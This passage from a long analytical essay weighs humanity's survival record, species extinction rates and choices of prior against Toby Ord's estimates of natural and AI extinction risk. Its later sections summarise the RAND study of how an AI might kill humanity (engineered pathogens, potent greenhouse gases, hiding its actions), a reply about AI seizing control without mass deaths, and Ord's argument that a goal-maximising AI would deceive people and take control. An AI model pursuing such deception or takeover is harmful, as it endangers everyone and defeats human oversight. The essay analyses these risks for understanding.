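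This matters for Ord's case because his low estimate of natural risk draws on the survival record. According to Thomas, *The Precipice* describes the shadow as leading to a form of survivorship bias, and Ord, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall concede in their paper that a nearly fixed wait for observers would remove most or all of the information. Ord is still confident in the result. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he said that humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival are "not just a selection effect", because species typically last about 10,000 centuries.

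Some researchers still argue that the anthropic shadow is real, although the effect they find is not always large. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues that it could shorten the Earth's remaining habitable time by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years.

Thomas's argument seems stronger than the one it is meant to refute, but the bound does not depend on it. Accepting the correction, and allowing that observers might have appeared early, weakens the bound by less than a factor of two.

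### Other species

Ord's remark about species suggests checking the bound against the extinction records of other animals. This avoids the philosophical dispute because most of those extinctions had no bearing on whether humans would exist to study them.

Biologists measure background extinction in extinctions per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means that a species has about a one in a million chance of dying out each year. In those units, the likely limit from 200,000 years of human survival is 11.5 and the near-certain limit is 69. Estimates for mammals, collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, are all much lower:

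| Estimate | Extinctions per million species-years | Equivalent risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals, highest fossil estimate | 1.8 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Mammals of the past 66 million years, fossils | 0.4 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Primates, from family trees of living species | 0.219 to 0.359 | 1 in 46,000 to 1 in 28,000 |
| Mammals, from family trees of living species | 0.023 | 1 in 430,000 |

The fossil rates are the safer comparison, because the estimates from family trees rely on genetic differences between living species, a method other biologists have criticised. Even the highest fossil rate is less than a sixth of the likely limit. But it is above the limit of about 1.15 from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, so the mammal rates support the species bound more clearly than the genus bound.

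Humans are not typical mammals. Our large population, wide range and varied diet should make extinction less likely, but large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, are a smaller but more relevant sample. The median duration of a hominin species in the fossil record is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossils. Half of all species are gone by the median duration, so if the risk is constant, the yearly rate is 0.693 divided by that duration. The two durations give extinction risks of about 1 in 8,900 and 1 in 14,000 a century, on either side of Ord's 1 in 10,000.

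That agreement is only rough, because there are few hominin species and specialists disagree about where one ends and the next begins. Our own lineage probably also helped drive some of them extinct, so not all of those losses were natural.

### Hazards and mass extinctions

The bound would be wrong if a hazard certain to kill everyone happened more often than the bound allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compared the bound with published frequencies for several kinds of disaster. The last column below shows how many of each we would expect in 200,000 years.

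| Hazard | Average interval | Chance per century | Expected in 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of at least 1 km | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | 0.4 |
| Asteroid of at least 5 km | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 | 0.03 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³, 2004 estimate | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 | 0.2 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³, 2018 estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 | 12 |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 | 0.006 |
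| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | 0.002 |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.001 |

Only the 2018 estimate for supervolcanoes comes close to the bound. At 1 in 17,000 a year, it is slightly below the near-certain limit of 1 in 14,500, although the paper that sets the limit describes it as above. It is well above the likely limit of 1 in 87,000, but the two are compatible if most of these eruptions are survivable. With about 12 of them in 200,000 years, the likely limit allows each one at most about a 1 in 5 chance of ending the species.

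The real figure is probably much lower, because eruptions just over 1,000 km³ are the smallest in their class. The flood basalts linked to mass extinctions are far larger and far rarer. Asteroids of 1 km are probably not large enough to kill everyone either, and the paper cites an estimate that impacts severe enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis occur about once every 15 million years.

Mass extinctions provide a check that does not require a list of causes. There have been 5 major ones and 13 smaller ones in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. That is a rate of 1 in 300,000 a century. Even if all 18 would have killed all humans, they would account for only a thirtieth of Ord's natural total.

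The shadow could in principle hide an even worse catastrophe, one that ended all complex life, because no record we could read would show it. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit covers the case where that loss is permanent. The mammal and hominin rates already include background extinctions, which happen between the great disasters and account for the rest of the risk to a typical species.

### Claimed near-extinctions

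Humans might have come so close to dying out that their survival looks like luck. The usual example is the Toba eruption. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that it conceivably reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, and call it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened. An earlier version of their argument, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), attributes the same figure to "at least one speculative hypothesis".

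Later evidence has mostly gone against it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite sediment from Lake Malawi that shows no volcanic winter in East Africa at the time, and a site in South Africa where people thrived before and after the eruption. Climate records averaged over decades could miss a short disaster followed by a quick recovery. But most great ape species show no population crash at that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans, and an eruption that nearly wiped out humans would probably have affected more of their relatives.

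Toba would be consistent with the bound even if the story were true. The toy calculation assumes a 50% chance of an eruption per million years and a 90% chance that it causes extinction. This gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 2.2 million a year, or 1 in 22,000 a century, which is about 25 times lower than the likely limit. A very deadly kind of disaster adds little to the yearly risk if it is rare enough.

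In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of more than 3,000 living people and inferred that our ancestors' breeding population fell to about 1,280 around 930,000 years ago and stayed there until around 813,000 years ago. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2025) reanalysed the result and concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact, and Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found insufficient evidence for a severe crash.

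If the crash did happen, it came long before the 200,000-year record begins, so it doesn't affect the main limits. It falls within the two-million-year record of the genus, where it could mean that our ancestors were lucky to survive. But the crash lasted about 1,170 centuries, and even at an extinction risk of 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 130,000. A population of a little over a thousand breeding adults must therefore have been fairly safe from natural hazards.

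## How to decide whether the bound limits human-made risks

The bound on natural extinction, about 1 in 870 a century, agrees with the other records, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years. It doesn't cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI, because humans lived without them for nearly all of that time.

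The Neanderthals show how much the condition can matter. Gott says they lasted 300,000 years. Near the end of that time, a Neanderthal using the survival formula would have got a likely limit of about 1 in 1,300 a century. That could have been right for volcanoes, cold and disease, but it left out the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe our species' likely part in the extinction of other human species as an early form of human-made risk. A single case picked in hindsight can't tell us how often a newcomer has that effect, but it shows that a sound limit on old dangers can be useless for a new one.

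### Adding natural and human-made risk

Humanity gets through a century only if it escapes both natural and human-made extinction. If *n* is the natural risk, *h* is the human-made risk and the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *n*)(1 − *h*) = *n* + *h* − *nh*.

When both risks are small, the total risk is almost exactly their sum. Ord puts the natural risk, *n*, at 1 in 10,000 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. If we use his AI estimate as the human-made risk, *h*, and for simplicity treat all of it as extinction risk, the total is 10.009%. If *n* were as high as the near-certain limit of 1 in 145, the total would be 10.6%.

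Someone can therefore believe both of Ord's figures without contradiction, since the survival record limits only *n*. A very low *n* doesn't make *h* larger, but it does raise the human-made share of the total risk.

At Ord's estimate of natural risk, humans had an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Adding a human-made risk of 1 in 10 per century from 1945 onwards lowers that chance to 75%. Our survival so far is therefore nearly as probable with the extra risk as without it.

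### What survival since 1945 can show

A reader might hope to bound human-made risk in the same way as natural risk, using the years since the first nuclear weapons. In 2026 that record is 81 years long. If the total risk had been Ord's 1 in 6 a century throughout, the chance of surviving it would have been (5/6)^0.81, or about 86%. Other constant risks give these results:

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 81 years |
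|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 6 | 86% |
| 1 in 2 | 57% |
| 9 in 10 | 15% |

The limit of 1 in 870 a century for natural risk came from a test that uses a relative likelihood of one in ten. Applied to this record, the same test gives a limit of about 94% a century. Someone who started with even odds between a risk of 1 in 6 a century and a risk near zero should still give the 1 in 6 figure a probability of 46% after seeing this record.

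For AI, even 81 years overstates the relevant track record. No system more capable than humanity existed in 1945 or 1985, so surviving those years is no evidence about what would happen with one.

A short record can just as easily lead to an alarming conclusion. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) gives the yearly probability of something that has not happened in *n* years as 1 divided by 3*n*. For 200,000 years of human survival, the formula gives about 2 in a million. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper, it gives about 4 in 1,000, which is roughly three orders of magnitude higher.

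The whole difference comes from the lengths of the two records. The same formula would give a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 9 for anything invented three years ago, even something harmless. The rule of succession, a better-known formula for events without a precedent, depends on the length of the record in the same way. A high figure from such a formula reflects a lack of data, so evidence of danger has to come from elsewhere.

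### Ord's argument from an open prior

In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord accepts that the lack of a record doesn't show that human-made risks are high. He argues that, before looking at the evidence, someone might find several causes of extinction plausible, including asteroids. Humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival then lower the probability they give to asteroids. A new technology has no comparable record, so its probability stays near where it started until other evidence changes it.

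Suppose someone thinks a hazard is equally likely to carry a risk of 1% a century or 1 in 10,000 a century. If the hazard has been around for 2,000 centuries, our survival makes the lower risk about 440 million times as likely as the higher one. If it dates from 1945, the probability of the higher risk falls only from 50% to 49.8%.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 1 in 10,000 for a new technology would also stay near that figure, without ignoring the survival record.

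Another difficulty, raised by interviewer Arden Koehler, is that if uncertainty is a reason for concern, we should worry most about the things we know least about, including things nobody has thought of. Ord agreed that this reasoning could prove too much. He said he would be a lot less worried about AI without two positive arguments: that humans control the planet because of something like intelligence, and that an AI which relentlessly maximises a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control from them. The absence of a bound therefore allows for a high estimate, but Ord's estimate depends on those arguments.

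### Estimates that exceed the bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this part of their paper is much more speculative. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. The researchers suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in human extinction through nuclear winter, a period of cold and darkness caused by smoke from burning cities. This would put the risk of extinction that year between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000. That is more than four times the near-certain limit for natural extinction, and more than 250 times the likely limit from the record of the genus *Homo*.

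The comparison is between the most dangerous year of the nuclear age and a long-run average. If 1962 were the only such year since 1945, the average would be between 1 in 243,000 and 1 in 162,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 1,600 a century. That is below the likely limit on natural risk of 1 in 870 a century, but four to six times Ord's estimate of natural risk.

The 0.1% is also only an assumption. If 1 in 100,000 nuclear wars would kill everyone, the average would fall well below Ord's natural total. The example is useful mainly for showing how little it takes for a human-made risk to exceed the natural one.

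Their other example is climate change. They cite a rough suggestion of a 1% chance that human activity warms the planet by 20°C, which would make it largely uninhabitable. But a year later Ord, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin and colleagues that models of up to about 20°C of warming still seemed to leave substantial habitable areas. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change comes mostly from the possibility that scientists have missed a mechanism, as they did with nuclear winter, which nobody thought of until the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first nuclear weapons.

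### Natural hazards in a changed world

Some hazards besides natural pandemics are also partly human-made. For example, a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

The bound still helps here, because it shows how much human activity must have raised the risk for a claim to be true. Suppose someone claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The natural limit is 1 in 14,500 a year on the strictest standard of proof and 1 in 870,000 on the most optimistic reading. Modern conditions must therefore have made disease at least 14 times more dangerous by the first limit, or 870 times by the second, and the person making the claim has to explain how. More generally, if a hazard is more than twice as dangerous as the bound allows, most of the danger must come from human activity.

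AI can't be checked this way, because there is no natural rate of AI catastrophe to multiply.

Baum's caution about the fragile systems of modern civilisation also applies to the natural bound. He separates a risk into the hazard, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability. He accepts that the hazards have probably been steady, since it would be an odd coincidence if asteroids or volcanoes became more dangerous just as civilisation appeared. But the people, and what they depend on, have changed greatly.

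Ord draws the opposite conclusion from the same change. Our species lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of its 200,000 years, and a change in that one continent's climate might have wiped it out. People now live on several continents and grow many different crops.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Baum is concerned with the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Humanity is harder to wipe out now that people are spread across the world, but their dependence on complex systems may make civilisation more likely to collapse. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, so its survival sets a much looser limit on the risk of collapse, about 2.3% a century by the formula for natural extinction. If Baum is right, natural existential risk could be well above 1 in 10,000, which would narrow the gap between it and AI risk without changing the estimate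 for AI.

### Where nature has already run the experiment

A few human-made risks have a long natural record. Some physicists once worried that particle accelerators might create a black hole or trigger a collapse of the vacuum. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding at much higher energies for billions of years without any such effect. The 2025 Cambridge review of extinction causes counts this as some evidence of safety and reports estimates of the risk from one accelerator ranging from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000.

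The test is whether nature has done the same thing before, whatever the technology is called. Laboratory research that makes an existing virus somewhat more infectious partly passes. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such viruses are not very different from wild ones, and he doesn't think much of the risk from engineered disease comes from them. Weapons programmes are further from anything in nature, because a wild virus needs enough living hosts to spread, whereas a weapons designer may want to kill them all.

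Mirror bacteria are at the far end of the range. They are a proposed form of life whose molecules would be mirror images of those in every known organism. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards creating them, because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. The billions of years in which ordinary bacteria have existed are little evidence that this wouldn't happen.

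For AI, the closest natural event is the arrival of a more capable species, as in Ord's comparison with blackbirds and orangutans. The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since those animals did not design humans, but there is no long record of harmless cases that would count against it.

### Resilience

The best argument for extending the bound to AI starts from why humans have survived. They may have survived because deadly events are rare, because humans are hard to kill, or both. If being hard to kill explains much of their survival, it should also give them some protection against new dangers.

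When Koehler put a version of this to him, Ord said he hadn't thought about it much while writing the book. He agreed that the survival record might slightly lower estimates of human-made risks. Humans have lived through glacial periods and the warmer spells between them, and the last big warming, about 12,000 years ago, came around the time farming began. He added that those swings were between today's temperatures and colder ones, so they are less reassuring about a much hotter world.

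The argument works best when a new danger would kill in the same way as an old one. A huge eruption and a nuclear war could both fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests. Humans have survived that kind of darkness, most recently on a large scale after Toba, which is some evidence that they could survive a nuclear winter.

It is fairly weak evidence, however, because there have been so few trials. Even if humans survived 12 supereruptions, each one could still have had nearly a 1 in 5 chance of killing everyone. Humans would have to survive about 230 eruptions to bring that limit down to 1%.

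Wiblin suggested a different reason for reassurance. Disasters that kill millions seem to happen less often than he would expect given how easy they look to cause, so perhaps few people want to cause them. Ord thought this was a good point but said it depends on how many people have the means. If a new tool gives that power to a thousand or a million times as many people, the good behaviour of the few who had it before is a poor guide to how the rest will behave.

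### Which AI scenarios resilience would help against

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, applies the resilience argument to AI in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. They asked whether an AI could do so using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try.

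Their hypothesis held up for nuclear weapons. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. Ordinary global warming would also leave habitable places, even if only near the poles.

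The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, and that an AI could release them quickly around the world. The AI's main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off.

Dispersal gave no protection in their worst climate scenario. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

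| Scenario | Does dispersal protect the species? |
|---|---|
| AI starts a nuclear war | Probably |
| AI speeds up ordinary global warming | Probably |
| AI releases several engineered pathogens | Partly, if isolated groups can stay hidden and safe |
| AI makes very powerful greenhouse gases in bulk | No |
| AI takes control and leaves people alive | No, because nobody needs to die |

Vermeer stresses that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going after society began to collapse. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. Natural hazards have none of these abilities and do not pursue survivors, so we can learn very little from humanity's survival of 200,000 years of asteroids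 and eruptions about how humans would fare against something that did.

The last row of the table comes from *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory. It argues that taking control of people requires far fewer deaths than killing them all. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so being spread across the planet would not save people.

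One reader objected that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had set out to study methods of extinction. That seems a fair defence of RAND's study, but it doesn't help anyone use the study against Ord's 1 in 10, because his estimate includes a permanent loss of control in which people survive. The Rotterdam example is also flawed. The Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and the occupation ended within five years, whereas an existential catastrophe has to be permanent.

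Resilience could reasonably lower an estimate of AI risk, but how much depends on the scenarios behind the estimate. If half of a 10% estimate came from disasters like nuclear war, and humanity's dispersal removed nearly all of that half, about 5% would remain. To bring 10% down to Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000, resilience would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 of the AI catastrophes he has in mind. Humanity's survival record gives no evidence that resilience would work that well against a danger that can plan.

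### How good the evidence is for each risk

The Cambridge review shows that researchers estimate risks in very different ways. For asteroids, they no longer have to rely on past impact rates. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of those more than 1 km wide, which puts the chance of such an impact in the next century at about 1 in 120,000, compared with about 1 in 5,000 based on the long-run average.

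| Risk | How often might it happen? | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Telescope surveys of nearly all the large ones | Disputed even for an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs |
| Supervolcano | Geological traces, with a Toba-sized eruption every 60,000 to 6 million years | Volcanologists doubt that one eruption could |
| Natural pandemic | Many recorded epidemics | No credible route known for disease acting alone |
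| Nuclear war | Known arsenals and a short history of crises | Climate models disagree about the smoke, and extinction looks unlikely |
| Engineered pandemic | A few weapons programmes and attacks by small groups | Judgements range from "extremely low" to Ord's 1 in 30 |
| Advanced AI | Forecasts and surveys of researchers | Arguments about systems that do not yet exist |

The evidence about frequency is weaker for risks lower in the table. The evidence about lethality is poor for almost every risk, and for several of the better-studied ones it suggests that some people would survive. One group of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, which would still leave around 3 billion alive. Another group expects much less smoke and milder effects.

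When scientists have been able to study a proposed cause of extinction in detail, they have tended to find that killing everyone is very hard. A sceptic can reasonably expect closer study to lower the AI estimate too. But researchers reached those findings by examining physical limits, such as the amount of soot a fire can produce or the number of warheads in existence. Nobody yet knows the equivalent limits for an AI more capable than humanity.

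## How to choose a starting probability for a risk without a record

No AI more capable than humanity exists yet, so nobody can count how often such systems cause catastrophes. An estimate of that risk therefore depends heavily on the probability a person starts with, before weighing arguments about AI in particular. Methods that all sound reasonable give starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 2.

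### Carrying over the natural rate

The most cautious method treats AI as one more hazard and gives it the same extinction risk as nature. Ord's best guess for that risk is 1 in 10,000 a century, and the survival of *Homo sapiens* suggests it is likely below 1 in 870 a century. Both figures rest on a long record and reflect the sensible expectation that any given danger will probably not kill everyone.

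The natural extinction record covers only hazards that people have always lived with, so it holds no information about AI in either direction. Someone who starts at 1 in 870 assumes that AI is about as dangerous as all of nature could plausibly be. Nature is a questionable scale for this risk because AI, unlike asteroids, can become more capable from one year to the next, so 1 in 870 may not be as high an estimate as it seems.

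A sceptic can still reasonably use 1 in 10,000 to mean "very unlikely", but the number then expresses an attitude and lacks the precision of the survival record.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for events that have happened rarely or never. Suppose an event has some fixed chance *p* of happening in each trial, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the outset. The likelihood of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a long quiet record favours low values of *p*. Averaging *p* with those weights gives the chance that the event happens in the next trial:

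∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the answer is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of extinction in the next century, or 0.05%. Starting the count in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons, gives 81 years without extinction and a 1 in 83 chance of extinction next year. The chance of surviving the next hundred years is then 82/182, so the chance of extinction is 55%. If a century counts as one trial, the record since 1945 is only 0.81 of a trial, and the chance of extinction in the next century is 1/2.81, or 36%. Using the shorter record raises the estimate for the next century roughly a thousandfold.

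With no record, the rule gives a 50% chance of extinction in the next century if each trial is a century, and 99% if each trial is a year.

In 2019 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, a fellow Oxford academic, argued about the rule in the comments on MacAskill's forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* MacAskill objected that the answer changes with the starting date, which could be the dawn of the information age, the industrial revolution, the start of civilisation, or the origin of our species, our genus or the mammals. Ord's suggested repair was to add a judgement about how long one would have to wait, at the outset, for an even chance of the event. The rule then only keeps track of the time that has passed. If that waiting time is *T* years and *n* years have gone by quietly, one way to write the chance of the event in the next *t* years is

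*t*/(*n* + *t* + *T*).

For the 81 years since 1945, this gives the following results.

| Time for an even chance of extinction, judged at the start | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% |
| 100 years | 36% |
| 1,000 years | 8.5% |
| 10,000 years | 1.0% |
| 1 million years | 0.01% |

The 55% comes from assuming that humanity had only an even chance of surviving the first year. Nobody believes that, and the rule cannot supply a more sensible assumption. With so short a record, the result depends mostly on the judgement behind the starting assumption.

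Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to chances close to 0 and 1. It changes the formula to 1/(2*n* + 2). This halves the estimate based on 2,000 centuries to 1 in 4,002, but lowers the estimates based on the years since 1945 only to 33% and 28%.

A much bigger change comes from counting people instead of years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so measured in people, the next century is about a twentieth of human history. Ord's figure for a first catastrophe or other decisive event, based on the same 200,000 years of history, then rises from 0.05% to about 5%. With the Jeffreys prior, it becomes 2.5%. MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people. This makes sense for human-made dangers, since more people means more laboratories and more chances for someone to do something irreversible, but the chance of a volcanic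 eruption doesn't depend on how many people there are.

### The record of past technologies

People have invented many things, and none has ended humanity. MacAskill adds in his post that people often think new inventions are more dangerous than they are, citing trains, bicycles, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. He admits that these are anecdotes and would like someone to investigate how often people overreact and underreact. The notes to the interview by Wiblin and colleagues include a more dramatic example. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the heat might ignite the hydrogen in water and burn off the oceans.

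If each technology counts as a trial, the rule of succession turns this record into a probability that the next one kills everyone, but the result depends on which technologies are counted. The probability is about 1 in 1,000 for a list of 1,000 inventions, about 1 in 100 for a list of 100, and 1 in 4 for a list of only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The list of 100 seems the most defensible, because AI has more in common with electricity or the steam engine than with the bicycle, and a list of two contains hardly any information.

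These figures also assume that an AI more capable than humanity arrives. If the chance of that happening this century is only 50%, a risk of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 200.

The reassurance is weaker because experts have dismissed technologies as well as feared them. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later he was overseeing the first reactor. Two years before he achieved heavier-than-air flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was at least fifty years off. These mistakes about whether something would work suggest some caution about confident claims that AI will never surpass people.

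The other, more serious weakness is that every invention on the list was a tool, which can cause accidents or be misused but has no goals of its own. The record is therefore good evidence that people will survive ordinary accidents and misuse, but much weaker evidence that they would survive a machine that pursues its own goals.

### Species that met a more capable one

Another reference class is species that came to share the planet with a more capable one. For nearly all living species, the more capable one was humans, and biologists have estimated how they have fared. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, put the typical background rate at around 0.1 extinctions per million species-years, a tenth of the benchmark that earlier researchers had used. They used fossils, family trees built with molecular data, and the rate at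 which groups of species have grown.

The current extinction rate is often put at 100 to 1,000 times the background rate. De Vos and colleagues conclude that it is about 1,000 times background and will probably reach 10,000 times. The range partly reflects different estimates of the background rate, since the present rate is 1,000 times their estimate but only 100 times the older one. The present rate is about 100 extinctions per million species-years, which gives an average species a 1% chance of dying out each century. At their projected future rate, that chance would be 9.5%.

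That almost exactly matches Ord's figure for AI, but the match is a coincidence. The average species in this calculation is probably an insect or a plant with a small range. Humans number over eight billion and live on every continent, so they should be harder for an equally powerful rival to eliminate by accident.

Recent extinction rates are also disputed, and if today's rate is lower than De Vos and colleagues assume, projecting their rate forward exaggerates the danger. Some of the extinctions are also a poor comparison for AI, because rats that reach an island by ship and eat flightless birds' eggs don't drive the birds extinct by being more intelligent.

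Our nearest relatives fared far worse than the average species. Neanderthals, Denisovans and several other kinds of human overlapped with *Homo sapiens*, and all of them are extinct. If four such species met ours and all four disappeared, the rule of succession gives the next one a 5 in 6 chance of disappearing too. But the four cases are far from independent, since the same species arrived each time, and the climate may also have contributed. The extinctions were also slow. If two species overlapped for 5,000 years before one vanished, the average risk was about 2% a century.

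These figures are all for extinction, whereas Ord's comparison with orangutans and blackbirds is about control. Orangutans still exist, but their survival depends on what people do with forests. Almost every large land animal is in a similar position. Someone who counts loss of control as the bad outcome should therefore put its probability close to 100% when a species meets a more capable one.

The main difference between AI and the human threat to orangutans is that humans build AI. Developers can try to train an AI to care about people, test early versions, keep the means to switch it off, and stop if the results look bad. Orangutans had no such control over how humans developed. Humans also evolved by competing for food and land, and they had no reason to value other species' welfare except where it served their own. Ord himself said in 2020 that the comparison would hardly apply to a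 system that only answered questions, because such a system is "not remotely like a species".

However, some differences make the comparison more worrying. Neanderthals had thousands of years to adapt to their new neighbours, whereas software could improve within a few years. An AI could also copy itself, which no hominin could do. Building a system protects its builders only if they give it the goals they intended, and people who worry about AI doubt that they can.

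The species comparison shows that greater general ability can give one species control over another's future. It is better evidence for that step in the argument than for the final probability. Anyone who uses it to set the starting probability can't count it again as evidence for raising that probability.

### MacAskill's case for a very low prior

MacAskill starts from a much larger class, all the centuries humanity will have. He asks how likely it is that the present century is the most influential, meaning the one in which direct spending could do the most for the long-run future. He takes the end of natural star formation, about a trillion years away, as the limit, and gives humanity a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. That makes about a million expected centuries, so the prior for this one is 1 in a million. Considering only the first tenth of history raises it to 1 in 100,000.

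Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. MacAskill compares this with a randomised medical trial, where a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold of significance, corresponds to a ratio of about 3 under reasonable assumptions. Statisticians who follow Jeffreys call a ratio of 100 decisive.

The starting probability is even lower when MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, counts people instead of centuries. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times more likely if we are among them than if we are not. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be nearly that strong.

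MacAskill also calls the claim that we live at the most important time in history "fishy", which he distinguishes from merely unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but seeing one isn't suspicious. If the cards are in perfect order, though, they probably weren't shuffled. Similarly, people who seem to be living at the most important time in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. They may be misled because the events of their own time are more vivid to them than those of other ages. MacAskill cites Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who described his king's chance to unify the country as "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

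He says he may be biased too, since he would like the world to take extinction risk more seriously whatever its size. After accounting for the evidence that the century is unusual, he put his own probability between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

Ord thinks that a tiny prior on a century being the most influential does not require a tiny prior on AI catastrophe. The first seems to imply the second because a catastrophe that people could have prevented would make its century a strong candidate for the most influential. But the low prior on influence rests on the assumption that humanity will probably have an enormous number of centuries, which already includes a view about how likely extinction is. The low prior is even compatible with a 50% chance of extinction in the next century, because halving an expected million centuries still leaves half a million.

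In a correction of March 2020, MacAskill narrowed his claim to the case where this century is the most influential and an enormous future lies ahead. The narrower argument does not directly apply to a century that ends in extinction, because no enormous future follows it. It does challenge a common combination of beliefs. Someone who expects a 10% risk from AI this century, followed by lasting safety if we survive, must think it quite probable that this century is the most influential. If they find that incredible, they have to stop believing in either the high risk or the lasting safety.

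Ord also objects to spreading the probability evenly over a long future. Extinction can happen only once, so the probability that it happens in a given century should be lower for later centuries. The rule of succession has this property. Applied from the first century, it gives a 1 in 2 chance of extinction in that century, 1 in 6 in the second and 1 in 12 in the third.

MacAskill replied that the same rule gives absurd results in other cases. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person who would ever live, even if they expected billions to follow. If there were exactly three people, the rule's probabilities that each was the most influential would add up to only three quarters, although one of them has to be. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for such comparisons when the total population is fixed. He would use it for events that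 can happen only once, such as extinction.

Ord's point about timing seems right here, so the starting probability need not be 1 in a million, but it does not establish his 1 in 20. One commenter noted that a prior spread evenly over the whole future would have made it almost unbelievable that humanity reached the Moon within its first million years. Another replied that Ord's kind of prior would have made it almost unbelievable that such things took so long. In the 2020 interview, Ord accepted a version of that reply as the best objection to his approach because, applied naively, his prior makes it almost certain that the most influential century is in the past.

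Ord's most useful argument holds whether he or MacAskill is right. Someone who is 90% confident in MacAskill's prior of 1 in a million and 10% confident in Ord's prior of 1 in 20 should take the weighted average. That is about 1 in 200, almost all of it from Ord's prior. MacAskill accepted in the comments that uncertainty over the prior would outweigh his own choice of one.

The same averaging applies to the natural rate. With 90% weight on 1 in 10,000 and 10% on 1 in 20, the starting probability is about 1 in 200. To stay near 1 in 10,000, a person must be almost certain that every method giving a higher figure is wrong, and the state of the debate hardly justifies that confidence. But one badly chosen high figure can dominate the average, so the 55% from the rule of succession shouldn't be included merely because it can be calculated.

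### Open priors and the burden of proof

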